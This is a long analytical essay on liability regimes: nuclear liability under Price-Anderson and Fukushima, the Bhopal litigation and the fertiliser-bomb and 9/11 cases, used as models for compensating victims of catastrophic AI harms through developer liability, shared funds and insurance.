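Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage to the public. The site's insurance pays $500 million, which leaves $9.5 billion to be split among 95 reactors, or $100 million each. At $24.7 million a year per reactor, the owners would take just over four years to pay. Each company owes $100 million for every reactor it owns, regardless of whose reactor failed, so a company with 20 reactors owes $2 billion. An operator still has strong reasons to avoid an accident, since it would lose a very expensive plant, but its share of the compensation adds little to them.

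A worse accident would exhaust the scheme's funds. Arceneaux and colleagues report that reactor operators renewing their licences have estimated the off-site economic cost of the most extreme accidents at $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The table compares the $10 billion accident with a $56.8 billion one.

| Source of payment | $10 billion accident | $56.8 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| The site's private insurance | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
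| Retrospective premiums | $9.5 billion | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge | None | $0.8 billion |
| Above the cap, for Congress to decide | None | $40.5 billion |

No company has to pay the $40.5 billion. The law sets "full and prompt compensation" as Congress's goal. It requires the President to send Congress a compensation plan and suggest sources of money, but it does not identify a source in advance, and a future Congress could decide to pay less. Once a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the scheme can pay out no more than 15% of the money without the court's approval. The court's plan must also set money aside for illnesses that appear later, so that people with immediate losses do not use up the fund before others develop cancer.

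### Waived defences and channelled claims

In 1966, Congress added a rule that removes the need to prove fault when the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which requires both a substantial release of radiation and substantial damage off the site. The operator can then no longer argue that it took reasonable care, that the victim was careless, or, if the victim sued within three years of learning of the injury and its cause, that the claim is too old. Victims must still prove their injury or property damage, the amount of their loss, and that the radiation caused it. Without a declaration, most federal courts have asked whether the plant exceeded the federal limits on radiation doses, which makes fault an issue again.

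The scheme also covers accidents caused by theft or sabotage, but not those caused by acts of war. Victims of sabotage would therefore have a source of compensation, whereas in an ordinary negligence case the operator might escape liability by arguing that the sabotage was a superseding cause. Under a related principle, nuclear operators are responsible for third parties' acts if their own security was inadequate. Kierans and colleagues draw on this principle to argue that AI companies should remain responsible for harm from their systems when other people misuse them.

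Channelling sends all claims from an accident to one party. The American version is called economic channelling because it determines who pays but does not limit who can be sued. If a victim sues the maker of a faulty valve and a court finds the maker liable, the operator's cover pays the damages. In practice, victims can bring their claims straight to the operator.

The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the main international treaties on nuclear liability, use legal channelling. Only the operator is liable, so a victim's claim against a supplier such as a valve maker fails. The operator can recover its money only from a supplier whose contract expressly allows it, or from an individual who intended to cause the damage. Victims draw on the operator's cover under both legal and economic channelling, but legal channelling also protects suppliers from lawsuits. Its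 drawback is that a careless designer has no liability to victims, though economic channelling leaves the designer with almost as little to pay. A newer treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, has a special clause that let the United States join while keeping its own system. The treaty would currently provide up to about $57 million in extra compensation after an American accident.

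India long resisted full channelling. Its 2010 liability law, passed with the Bhopal disaster in mind, let an operator recover compensation from a supplier for defective equipment or substandard services, even if their contract did not allow it. American reactor makers cited the clause as a reason to stay away, although price and land were also obstacles. In December 2025 India's parliament replaced the law with the SHANTI Act, which dropped the clause and let private companies operate reactors. Operators can now recover from suppliers only if a contract allows it or someone intended the damage. The new law caps an operator's liability according to the size of its reactor, at no more than 30 billion rupees (about $330 million), roughly one-fiftieth of the American cap.

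### Compensation after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

No American nuclear accident has led to claims larger than the site's own insurance could cover. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, when private insurers had $140 million available. The insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses.

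The insurers paid about $71 million, of which Arceneaux and colleagues count $42 million as compensation and $29 million as expenses. The NRC never declared an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the defences were not waived for people who blamed the accident for illnesses. Liability without fault, the best-known feature of the scheme, therefore went unused in the accident that tested the scheme most. In 1996 a federal judge rejected about 2,000 of the illness claims for lack of evidence that the plaintiffs had received enough radiation, and the last litigation ended in 2003.

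Cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million, many times what the public received. Public liability insurance does not cover damage to the plant. After the accident, the NRC required operators to carry separate insurance for the site, now at least $1.06 billion, so that a company in financial trouble could still make a damaged reactor safe.

The losses from the Fukushima accident were far larger than the insurance. Japan belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention in 2011, but its own law also made the operator solely liable without fault. Unlike American law, it set no cap. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had compulsory cover of 120 billion yen for the site, about $1.5 billion at the time. Because an earthquake had set off the accident, the government had to provide that money instead of private insurers.

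The sum was far too small, so Japan created a public body to supply TEPCO with funds from government bonds. TEPCO and other nuclear utilities repay the money through yearly contributions. In 2012 the state also took a majority of TEPCO's voting shares. By December 2023 the government's estimate of the total cost, including decommissioning and decontamination, had reached 23.4 trillion yen, nearly 200 times the compulsory cover. TEPCO's customers, the customers of other utilities and taxpayers each bear part of it. Several thousand people also sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors, but a Tokyo court dismissed the case in 2016 because the law allowed claims only against the operator.

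TEPCO's liability was unlimited, but its funds were limited, and the state kept the company in business partly so that it could go on compensating people. Some of the cost therefore passed to the public, much as it would in the United States for damage above the cap. According to the Congressional Research Service, the cap for a similar accident involving three reactors at one American site would be $47.8 billion, because reactor owners would owe retrospective premiums for each reactor that failed. Citing media reports, it puts damage to the public at Fukushima at more than $90 billion.

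### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics of Price-Anderson argue that the cap is a subsidy, because the industry does not have to insure itself against the worst accidents and can sell electricity more cheaply as a result. If an accident costing $40 billion more than the cap has a one in a million chance of happening at a given reactor each year, the owner avoids an expected cost of $40,000 a year. If the chance is one in 10,000, the owner avoids $4 million a year. Nobody can measure such small probabilities precisely, so estimates of the subsidy vary widely.

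The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy from the liability cap at about $22 million per reactor per year under the 1988 rules. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes revised their calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. For today's 95 reactors, the highest and lowest of these estimates amount to about $2.1 billion and $57 million a year.

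Some critics also doubt that the money below the cap is secure. Reitze and Rowe (1987) argued that the scheme was badly underfunded and that premiums due only after an accident created an illusion of cover. Congress raised the limit more than tenfold the following year, but the scheme still depends on reactor owners being able to pay after an accident. Arceneaux and colleagues found that the companies they examined could afford between $20 million and $50 million per reactor per year, but that smaller companies and owners of several reactors might struggle to pay more. The current annual maximum of $24.7 million per reactor is near the bottom of this range.

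Defenders of the cap reply that victims would be worse off under unlimited liability. Brown (2021), writing for a group of energy contractors, points out that an ordinary lawsuit could bankrupt the company and leave the injured with nothing. Price-Anderson makes up to $16.3 billion available, whoever was at fault, and has cost taxpayers very little. These are good arguments for compulsory insurance and for sharing losses across the industry, but they do not show that the industry's payments should stop at $16.3 billion. The industry's protection from larger claims also has value even if taxpayers never have to cover them, just as free fire insurance has value to someone whose house never burns down.

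The subsidy is easier to see for small reactors. Those below 100 megawatts do not pay the retrospective premiums, and the government still pays for damage above their private insurance, up to a total of $560 million. The American company NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool. Under the rules the Congressional Research Service describes, a single policy of no more than $74 million would cover all six.

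### Trout's proposal for AI developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes limited, strict and exclusive liability for the developers of frontier models. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators might define these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon), or whether they affected critical infrastructure. Developers would have to buy insurance for them, and deployers and users would not be liable to the victims.

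Trout argues for the cap on the grounds that a developer can't pay more than it has, even if its liability is unlimited. If the law sets the cap well above what a developer could pay and requires the developer to insure up to that amount, victims receive more than they would under unlimited liability without insurance. Trout doubts that a cap far above, say, $200 billion would make companies more careful, and expects that it would mainly lead them to do less AI work. That would be a loss if the work was valuable. But if the work was risky enough, the public might be better off with less of it, and a cap would then remove a useful deterrent.

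Compulsory insurance would also counter developers' optimism. The companies that race ahead may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and they would have to pay a premium based on an outsider's estimate of the risk before any disaster. Trout expects insurers to inspect developers, pay for safety research and press for stricter regulation, because they would have to pool their money and so would have no competitors who could benefit from their work. Nuclear insurers already inspect plants. The industry also has its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which utilities must join to belong to their mutual insurer. The institute once took warnings that a utility had not heeded to the company's board and the NRC, which led to the departure of the utility's top executives.

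Utilities, however, had unusually good reasons to cooperate. Most sold power in their own regions and competed little for customers, and an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and an inspector who worked at several of them would see secrets very valuable to their rivals.

Nuclear law channels claims to the operator and away from the reactor's designer, whereas Trout's proposal would channel them to the AI developer and away from deployers. This makes sense when a developer runs its model on its own servers, since it is then both designer and operator. Trout also argues that deployers can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. The proposal makes less sense when a company downloads a model, removes its safeguards and connects it to a water system. Under exclusive liability, that company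 would owe the victims nothing, and the developer would pay for decisions it could not control. Letting the developer recover damages from a reckless deployer would reduce the problem, and nuclear contracts sometimes let operators recover from suppliers in this way.

A near miss is even harder to fit into a liability scheme, because if an AI agent almost shuts down a hospital but does no damage, nobody has a loss to claim. A regulator could still fine the developer or order an investigation, and an insurer could raise the developer's premium. These may be the most useful consequences of Trout's definition, but they are regulation and pricing more than liability.

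### Shared liability among frontier firms

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025), an article in *Lawfare*, proposes a closer counterpart to the retrospective premiums. The other frontier companies would pay when one of them causes a catastrophe and cannot cover the damages. Friedman's main model is the state guaranty funds that pay policyholders when an American insurer fails, using contributions from the surviving insurers.

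Each company's share would depend on its risk, calculated with a formula that might include computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. Suppose one company causes $100 billion of damage and can pay only $30 billion. If its four competitors account for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the remaining risk, they would owe $28 billion, $21 billion, $14 billion and $7 billion of the $70 billion shortfall. Reactor owners, by contrast, pay equal amounts per reactor however safe their plants are, and they start paying once the site's insurance runs out, even if the operator still has money to pay.

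The threat of such bills would give companies a reason to watch one another. Friedman suggests they might share safety tools, agree on outside audits or form a mutual insurer that charges careless members more. Because a company might take more risks if its competitors will pay for part of the damage, he would usually make it exhaust its own resources first. He allows exceptions where a company's collapse would make the public less safe, for example because a less scrupulous competitor would acquire its staff and technology.

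The formula for each company's share would be hard to get right. Revenue and computing power measure size better than danger. A large company with good safeguards could owe more than a small one that published a hazardous model, and reducing its risk would not lower its share unless the formula also measured safeguards. There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors. To raise the $15 billion that 95 reactors can provide, five companies would have to contribute $3 billion each, and a $200 billion fund would need $40 billion from each. If the catastrophe also destroyed confidence in AI, the payments would fall due as the companies' revenue collapsed. Developers in other countries might refuse to pay.

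Friedman acknowledges that the scheme would also do little if courts rarely found AI companies liable. It divides the cost of a judgment after a plaintiff has won, but does not change what the plaintiff must prove about duty, breach and causation.

### What AI lacks that nuclear power had

Nuclear insurers had almost no loss history in 1957 either. They risked only what they could afford to lose, and the government guaranteed most of the rest. The retrospective premiums also avoid the problem, because nobody has to estimate an accident's probability to divide its cost afterwards. The lack of data is therefore a strong objection to expecting large private policies for AI catastrophes, but a weaker one to making the industry pay after the event. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) questions whether public money should back private AI risks at all, because AI, unlike vaccines or low-carbon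 energy, does not clearly provide a public good.

AI models also change faster than reactors. A nuclear insurer can inspect a plant that will run for decades with much the same equipment, but an AI developer may give its main model new tools and then replace it within months. A yearly policy could cover several models that nobody had tested when the insurer set the premium. The insurer could demand a new assessment before every major release, but it would then be acting something like a licensing authority.

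Causation is difficult to prove even for radiation, because a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other cancer. A presidential commission that reported in 1990 considered paying victims in full when radiation was more likely than not the cause, and in part when the evidence was weaker. The same approach could work for AI. In the earlier example, where AI made the difference in four of every 14 successful attacks, a proportional rule would make the developer pay 29% of the damages instead of nothing. Establishing the percentage for a particular attack would be the main difficulty.

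Perhaps the greatest difficulty is defining the insured event. A nuclear incident involves radioactive material, which instruments can detect and often trace to its source, yet American courts still disagree about whether the event must occur at a licensed site. AI leaves no comparable physical trace. A killer might use a chatbot to choose a target, a search engine to find the address and a gun to commit the crime. If any attack that involved AI counted as a Critical AI Occurrence, the category would soon include a great deal of ordinary crime. But requiring AI to be the main cause would bring back the dispute over causation that strict liability was supposed to simplify.

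### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurers have begun to sell policies for the more predictable failures of AI. Tran describes major insurers piloting cover for financial losses from chatbots' false statements. The reinsurer Munich Re has for several years insured companies against AI systems that perform worse than promised, and insurers at Lloyd's of London now back similar policies through the start-up Armilla. When a system has a defined task and a measurable error rate, an insurer can test it before setting a price.

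Other insurers are withdrawing cover for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for AI-related bodily injury and property damage from the general liability policy that many businesses carry. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has drafted wording that excludes almost any use of AI from certain professional and management policies. Because insurers choose whether to adopt such exclusions, two businesses with the same chatbot may have different protection.

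AI developers have trouble finding enough insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although some of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. Even $300 million is less than the $500 million of private insurance at a single nuclear site, and OpenAI has no equivalent of the retrospective premiums that supplement that insurance.

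American home and business policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but victims can still be compensated through Price-Anderson. No similar scheme replaces the coverage lost when a policy excludes AI. If a business's chatbot helps cause a death and the business's insurer has adopted the broadest exclusion, the victim's family can collect only what the business or the model's developer is able to pay.

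## The Bhopal gas leak: the company that designed the plant and the company that ran it

When the pesticide plant at Bhopal leaked in December 1984, India had no compensation scheme for chemical accidents comparable to the American scheme for nuclear reactors, so the victims had to establish afterwards who was liable. Union Carbide India Limited owned and ran the plant. Its American parent, Union Carbide Corporation, had supplied the basic design and held 50.9% of the Indian company's shares. No civil court held a full trial on how to divide the blame between them.

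### The leak and the safety systems

The plant made pesticides from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. On the night of 2 December, several hundred kilograms of water got into a storage tank. The reaction heated the tank until the pressure forced open a relief valve, and gas escaped for about two hours. The wind carried it over the huts along the plant's southern edge and into the most crowded parts of the city. The New Indian Express's *42 years on, Bhopal gas tragedy survivors seek justice* puts the leak at around 40 tonnes.

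Union Carbide and India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research both published investigations in 1985. They disagreed about blame, but most of the plant's defences turned out to be out of action or too weak. Staff had shut down the refrigeration unit that should have kept the methyl isocyanate near 0°C, where it reacts more slowly. The tank was therefore always warmer than its temperature alarm's setting, which made the alarm useless. A scrubber meant to neutralise escaping gas was on standby and was far too small for a release of this size. Workers had removed a corroded length of pipe leading to the flare tower, which should have burned off any gas that passed the scrubber. The plant's water jets could not reach the top of the stack.

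Some of these failures were operational, such as the idle refrigeration unit and the missing pipe. Others came from the design, such as the small scrubber and the decision to keep tens of tonnes of MIC on the site. The Indian scientists criticised the storage of so much MIC for so long. Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's chairman, said in 1985 that the plant should not have been running in that condition, and his company held the local managers responsible.

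### The parent's part in the design

*In Re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster* (1986) gives the fullest account of the two companies' roles. Judge John Keenan of the United States District Court in New York had to decide only where the case should be heard, so he summarised sworn statements from both sides and expressly made no finding on liability.

Under two agreements of 1973, Union Carbide supplied a "process design", the basic plan of the plant, and technical services. The plaintiffs said the process design fixed everything important and nobody had changed anything of substance. They said at least nine of the parent's technicians had gone to India to monitor the project, and one of its engineers had approved the detailed drawings. Ranjit Dutta, a former manager at the subsidiary, replied on the company's behalf that nobody could build a plant from a process design. He said the detailed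 work took about 80% of the design hours, and a Bombay engineering firm did it under the subsidiary's supervision. He counted only four visits by the parent's process designers, and said Indian contractors had also supplied the MIC tank and its instruments.

Both accounts could be true. Engineers in Bombay may have done most of the work while the parent made the few decisions that mattered most, including how much MIC to store on the site. Edward Munoz, a former managing director of the subsidiary, swore that he had warned against storing large quantities and that Union Carbide had overruled him. Dutta denied that the question had ever come up, and said that Munoz was a paid consultant to one of the plaintiffs' lawyers. Keenan left the conflict to be resolved at trial, but no trial took place.

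The parent also had some warning of trouble at the plant. A leak of phosgene, another poison gas, killed a worker in December 1981, and reports of his death went to Union Carbide's management in the United States. A failed pump seal put at least 25 people in hospital the following February. Three of the parent's American employees surveyed the plant in May 1982 and reported "major" concerns. Union Carbide answered that its subsidiary had asked for the survey and was solely responsible for acting on it. The last American employee left Bhopal that year. In September 1984, a Union Carbide safety team warned of a possible runaway reaction in the MIC tanks at the company's plant in West Virginia. The company did not send this warning to Bhopal, and later said the warning concerned a different cooling system.

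India's government also played a part. It had approved the foreign design contracts, pressed the company to use Indian equipment and engineers, licensed the plant and investigated the earlier accidents.

Majority ownership does not normally make a parent liable for its subsidiary's debts, because shareholders risk only what they have invested. A victim can still hold the parent liable by showing that it was itself careless, for instance in designing the plant, or that it controlled the subsidiary so closely that a court should ignore the separation between them. India argued more broadly that a multinational group is in reality a single enterprise and should be liable as one for the hazards it creates.

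### The claim of sabotage

Union Carbide has long said that a disgruntled worker deliberately connected a water hose to the tank. The main support for this claim is a 1988 paper by Ashok Kalelkar of Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm that worked for the company. Kalelkar reported that an instrument supervisor had found a pressure gauge missing from the tank the next morning, which would have left an opening for a hose, and that staff had altered their logs to hide what they knew. Indian investigators thought that water had leaked into the tank while workers were washing nearby pipes. Kalelkar replied that this water would have had to rise more than three metres and pass several closed valves, and that a pipe on its route was dry when investigators drilled into it.

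The physical evidence counts strongly against the pipe-washing theory. The evidence against the worker is weaker, because it relies heavily on interviews that a paid consultant's team conducted long after the leak. Prosecutors never charged anyone with sabotage.

Sabotage would explain only how the water got in, not why the refrigeration was off, the flare tower was disconnected or the tank held so much MIC. A plant storing a poison that reacts violently with water has to allow for water getting in, by mistake or on purpose. Union Carbide could still have pleaded sabotage as a superseding cause, but the idle safeguards would have weakened that defence.

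### The American courts decline the case

American lawyers filed the first suit four days after the leak. Federal courts eventually received 145 suits on behalf of about 200,000 people. In March 1985, India passed a law that gave its government the exclusive right to represent the victims, and the government sued in New York the next month. Plaintiffs in American courts could have a jury trial, hire lawyers for a share of any winnings, and use broad powers to demand the other side's documents.

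Union Carbide asked Keenan to dismiss the case under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court decline a case when another country's courts are better placed to hear it. India's government argued that its own courts were too slow and too inexperienced with complex technology, while Union Carbide's experts, two eminent Indian advocates, defended those courts. Keenan sided with the company in 1986 because most of the witnesses and records were in India, many of the documents would need translating, and Indian agencies had regulated the plant. He also wrote that keeping the case would be "yet another example of imperialism".

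The judge attached three conditions, requiring Union Carbide to accept the jurisdiction of the Indian courts, pay any judgment they reached that met minimal standards of due process, and hand over evidence under the broad American rules. The company appealed, and in January 1987 the appeal court struck out the second and third conditions (digest of *In re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster at Bhopal, India*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1987). It found the payment condition unnecessary because New York law already enforced most foreign judgments, and the evidence condition unfair because it bound only Union Carbide. The victims' American lawyers had meanwhile been negotiating a $350 million settlement, which India firmly opposed. Krishnan (2020), in *Bhopal in the Federal Courts*, treats the American litigation as a failure of justice for the victims.

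### The 1989 settlement

India then sued Union Carbide in Bhopal for about $3.3 billion. The district judge ordered the company to pay 3.5 billion rupees while the case continued, and the state's High Court reduced this to 2.5 billion. Both sides appealed to India's Supreme Court. In February 1989, with some encouragement from the judges, the two sides settled all claims for $470 million, about 14% of what India had sought. Union Carbide admitted no liability. The parent paid roughly nine-tenths of the money and the subsidiary paid the rest. The settlement order also ended all criminal proceedings, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's summary of the terms.

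The Supreme Court of India's *Union of India v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2023) explains how the judges in 1989 justified the settlement amount, then about 7.5 billion rupees. They allocated roughly 5 billion for deaths and serious injuries, 2.25 billion for minor injuries and lost property, and 250 million for medical facilities. Their figures imply about 700 million rupees for 3,000 deaths, or some $14,600 per death. India later found many more victims than the judges had assumed.

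| Category | Number assumed in 1989 | India's count in its 2010 petition |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3,000 | 5,295 |
| Temporary disability | 20,000 | 35,455 |
| Minor injury | 50,000 | 527,894 |

By July 2024, India had paid 573,959 claimants, according to ministry figures in Gazzetta's *Μποπάλ*, a Greek news report. An equal share of the original $470 million would have been about $820 each. They received more because the government held the money in dollars while the rupee fell, and the fund earned interest. The fund eventually paid out about 30.6 billion rupees, an average of some 53,000 rupees each. About half of this went out only after a court order in 2004, nearly twenty years after the leak.

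Victims' groups challenged the settlement, and in 1991 India's Supreme Court upheld the sum but revived the criminal cases. It also ruled that the government must make up any shortfall and buy medical insurance for at least 100,000 people who might fall ill later, but the government never bought the insurance.

In 2010 the government asked the court to increase the settlement by 78.4 billion rupees, which DW's *India* (2023) put at $952 million. Some groups that joined the case wanted $8.1 billion, according to The Open University's *Bhopal 2023*. The petition also named Dow Chemical, which had bought Union Carbide in 2001. Five judges refused the request in March 2023. They held that a settlement is either valid or set aside, and that only fraud, which India had not alleged, could have overturned this one. India also did not want to cancel the settlement, because it would then have had to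 prove Union Carbide's liability from the beginning. The judges noted that the fund had been more than sufficient in every category except minor injuries, where India had paid people merely for having been in the affected areas that night. They called the government's failure to buy insurance gross negligence and would not make Union Carbide pay for it.

### The criminal convictions

Prosecutors originally charged the Indian managers with culpable homicide, which carried up to ten years in prison. In 1996 the Supreme Court reduced the charge to causing death by negligence, with a maximum of two years, because the evidence did not suggest that the managers knew they were likely to kill people. The Quint's *42 Years After Bhopal Gas Tragedy, The Wait for Justice Continues* reports that a Bhopal court convicted eight former officials of the subsidiary in 2010 and imposed two-year sentences.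 One of the eight had died during the trial.

None of the others went to prison. They got bail, and their appeals were still before a Bhopal court on 1 December 2026, when only three of them were alive, according to the Hindi news report *भोपाल गैस त्रासदी में हजारों मौत* (Pateria, 2026). The judgment, *State of Madhya Pradesh vs. Warren Anderson and Others* (2010), lists the parent company's chairman as an absconder. He died in the United States in 2014 without standing trial. The convictions therefore established negligence by the people who ran the plant but left the responsibility of its designers undecided.

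### Absolute liability

A year after Bhopal, Shriram's factory in Delhi leaked oleum, a form of concentrated sulphuric acid that gives off toxic fumes. In *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India* (1986), which arose from the leak, the Supreme Court of India created a new rule that a business in a hazardous industry must compensate everyone it injures in an accident, however careful it was.

This resembles the strict liability that English and Indian courts had taken from *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case of the 1860s about dangerous things that escape from someone's land. But the older rule applies only to unusual uses of land. It also excuses the owner if the cause was a natural disaster, a stranger's act or the victim's own fault, if the victim had consented to the danger, or in some cases if a statute authorised the activity. The Indian court removed all of these exceptions, so lawyers call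 the new rule absolute. It also made the duty impossible to delegate, so a business is liable even if its contractor was at fault.

The court reasoned that people outside a factory cannot work out which part of the process failed, and that only the business has the resources to discover the dangers and guard against them. It also reasoned that if the state lets a company run a hazardous plant for profit, the company should treat the cost of accidents as an overhead. The court said compensation must increase with the size and wealth of the business, so that it deters large companies as well as small ones. American courts, by contrast, usually measure compensation by the victim's loss and leave deterrence to punitive damages.

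Under absolute liability, at least the subsidiary could not have used sabotage as a defence. It is less clear whether the rule covers a parent company, because the court applied it to the "enterprise" engaged in the activity without saying whether that includes a majority shareholder. The High Court that set the interim payment in 1988 thought it did, reasoning that Union Carbide had controlled the subsidiary and was probably liable under the new rule.

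The settlement ended the case before the Supreme Court could decide the point. In 1991 one of its judges explained why a settlement had been safer than a judgment. The subsidiary's assets in India were worth only about 1 billion rupees (roughly $63 million at the rate used for the settlement), so most of any larger award would have had to come from the parent in the United States. India's rule of absolute liability strongly favoured the victims, but the United States did not recognise it, and an American court might have refused to enforce an award based on it as a denial of due process to the company. Indian courts have since used the rule against companies within their reach. InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, summarises a 1996 decision that applied it to companies responsible for toxic sludge.

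### A model's developer and its deployer

An AI developer and a separate deployer divide control much as the two Union Carbide companies did. The developer makes the basic design decisions and usually knows most about the dangers, while the deployer decides what to connect the model to and how closely to supervise it. If a model caused a disaster, test results the developer hadn't shared could matter as much in court as the 1982 survey and the 1984 warning might have at a Bhopal trial. But Union Carbide owned most of its subsidiary, whereas a developer usually owns no part of its deployers, so victims could not easily argue that the two are one enterprise. They would have to prove the developer's own negligence or a defect in the model. The Bhopal parties also spent two years disputing which country should hear the case, even though the leak happened at one site and most of the victims, witnesses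 and records were in one city. That dispute could be harder to settle if a model runs on servers in one country and injures people in several others.

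## Fertiliser bombs and hijacked airliners: products turned into weapons

Union Carbide blamed a saboteur for the Bhopal leak, but no court decided whether sabotage would have excused the company. American judges have faced a similar question in lawsuits over terrorist attacks. In the 1990s they dismissed claims against companies whose fertiliser had allegedly gone into two large bombs. But in 2003 a judge let claims proceed against the airlines whose planes terrorists had hijacked on 11 September 2001, and against Boeing over its cockpit doors.

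### The claims against the fertiliser makers

On 26 February 1993, a bomb exploded in the garage under the World Trade Center in New York and killed six people. The buildings' owner, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, sued three companies that it believed had made or sold the fertilisers in the bomb, including ammonium nitrate. It argued that they could have made their products much harder to detonate at little extra cost. An inventor had patented an additive for ammonium nitrate in 1968, and since 1985 anyone had been free to use it. After a bombing at the University of Wisconsin, several states had considered requiring such additives, but manufacturers opposed the bills and they failed. Some European countries had adopted restrictions, and Peru had banned sales in 1992 because guerrillas were making bombs from fertiliser.

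A federal judge in New Jersey dismissed the case before either side had gathered evidence. The Third Circuit appeal court upheld his decision in *Port Authority v. Arcadian Corp.* (1999). On a motion to dismiss, judges assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and ask whether the law would then provide a remedy. The companies therefore won even though the courts assumed they had passed up a cheap and effective safeguard. The trial judge had said at a hearing that he expected a jury to side with the Port Authority, but judges decide whether a duty exists, so no jury heard the case.

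The Third Circuit reasoned that a company selling a raw material that is safe in itself has no duty to stop a buyer from making it dangerous. The fertiliser could not explode until the bombers had altered it, and by then the makers had no control over it. The judges added that a manufacturer need not prevent a criminal use wholly foreign to the product's purpose. They cited a New York case in which a customer died after someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules and returned them to a shop's shelves. That court held that the manufacturer had no duty to design its capsules to prevent tampering, even though a poisoner had done the same thing four years earlier.

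The claim that the fertiliser was defective failed for much the same reason. The test under New Jersey law is whether a product is reasonably safe for its intended purpose, and nobody alleged that the fertiliser endangered farmers who spread it on their fields.

### The Oklahoma City case

A truck bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City on 19 April 1995 and killed 168 people. Victims sued ICI Explosives, alleging that it had made the ammonium nitrate in the bomb. They said that the ammonium nitrate was explosive-grade, and that a Kansas farm cooperative had sold it as ordinary fertiliser to one of the bombers, who gave a false name. Judge David Russell dismissed the suit in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc.* (1996), and the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeal court, upheld his ruling in 1998.

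Russell applied Oklahoma's test for a superseding cause, under which the later act must be independent of the defendant's, sufficient by itself to cause the harm, and not reasonably foreseeable. He found the bombing independent because it was not an ordinary response to the sale of fertiliser. He also found it sufficient, reasoning that the fertiliser may have made the crime possible but the bombers' actions directly caused the injuries. This reading is generous to defendants, since the bombers had to obtain an explosive to cause those injuries.

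Russell accepted that ICI could have foreseen that someone might try to bomb something in the United States with ammonium nitrate, but he considered this too general to establish foreseeability. He reasoned that the typical buyer was a farmer, and that a terrorist would not normally seek a bomb ingredient in a product labelled as fertiliser and supposedly incapable of such damage. The alleged mislabelling therefore helped ICI, which is odd if it was part of what ICI did wrong.

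The Tenth Circuit agreed that the bombers' crime was a superseding cause. According to LexPlug's *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives, USA, Inc.*, a summary for law students, the court also held that the fertiliser was not defective because it was not unreasonably dangerous to its ordinary consumer. Under that test, a product's danger to people who never buy it hardly counts. Both appeal courts rejected the argument that manufacturers should have warned their distributors about criminal buyers. The Third Circuit doubted that a warning would have stopped such determined men.

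The Third Circuit judged foreseeability as of 1993. It thought that one accident fifty years earlier, one American bombing almost thirty years earlier and scattered attacks abroad were not enough to make the World Trade Center bombing more than a remote possibility. Judge William Hoeveler agreed with the outcome but warned that both appeal decisions rested on "a slender and temporal reed". A manufacturer that knew about two huge fertiliser bombs and ignored an available safeguard might one day owe a duty that earlier manufacturers did not.

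### Federal rules on ammonium nitrate

The Third Circuit left any wider duty to legislators. Congress had already asked for a study. In 1998 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that nobody had yet found a practical way to make ammonium nitrate fertiliser impossible to detonate. The Port Authority might therefore have had trouble proving at trial what the judges had assumed in its favour.

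In December 2007 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security to register buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate. Registration was meant to catch purchases like the one the Oklahoma City victims described, made at a farm shop under a false name. The department proposed rules in August 2011 but had not issued final ones more than a decade later. A separate federal chemical plant security programme, which covered large stocks of ammonium nitrate, lapsed in July 2023 when Congress failed to renew it.

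### The airlines and the people on the ground

Most families of those killed on 11 September took compensation from a public fund. About seventy of the injured and bereaved, and ten owners of damaged property, sued instead. The airlines, their security contractors, Boeing and the owners of the World Trade Center asked Judge Alvin Hellerstein, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, to dismiss the claims. He refused almost all of the requests in *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003). Like the judges in the fertiliser cases, he had to assume that the allegations were true, and he did not decide whether anyone had been careless.

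The airlines accepted that they owed a duty of care to their passengers but not to people on the ground. Their lawyer conceded that an airline would owe such a duty if bad maintenance brought a plane down on someone's house, but argued that the attacks were different because terrorists had intervened and the potential liability was limitless. Hellerstein answered that the airlines and their contractors had controlled who came aboard and what they carried, and that the checks that protected passengers also protected people below. He gave little weight to the fear of unlimited claims because the number of victims, though very large, was not indefinite, and because Congress had limited the defendants' liability to their insurance to protect the airlines.

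No terrorist had flown a hijacked airliner into a building before. Hellerstein held that the airlines could be liable without having foreseen that specific attack, as long as the harm belonged to the class of dangers that screening was meant to prevent. He contrasted this with a New York case in which petrol station staff let a customer leave his engine running, and the car rolled and hit someone. The station was not liable, because the rule that drivers must switch off their engines at the pump is meant to prevent fires rather than rolling cars. Airlines screen passengers to prevent hijackings, and a hijacked plane may well crash.

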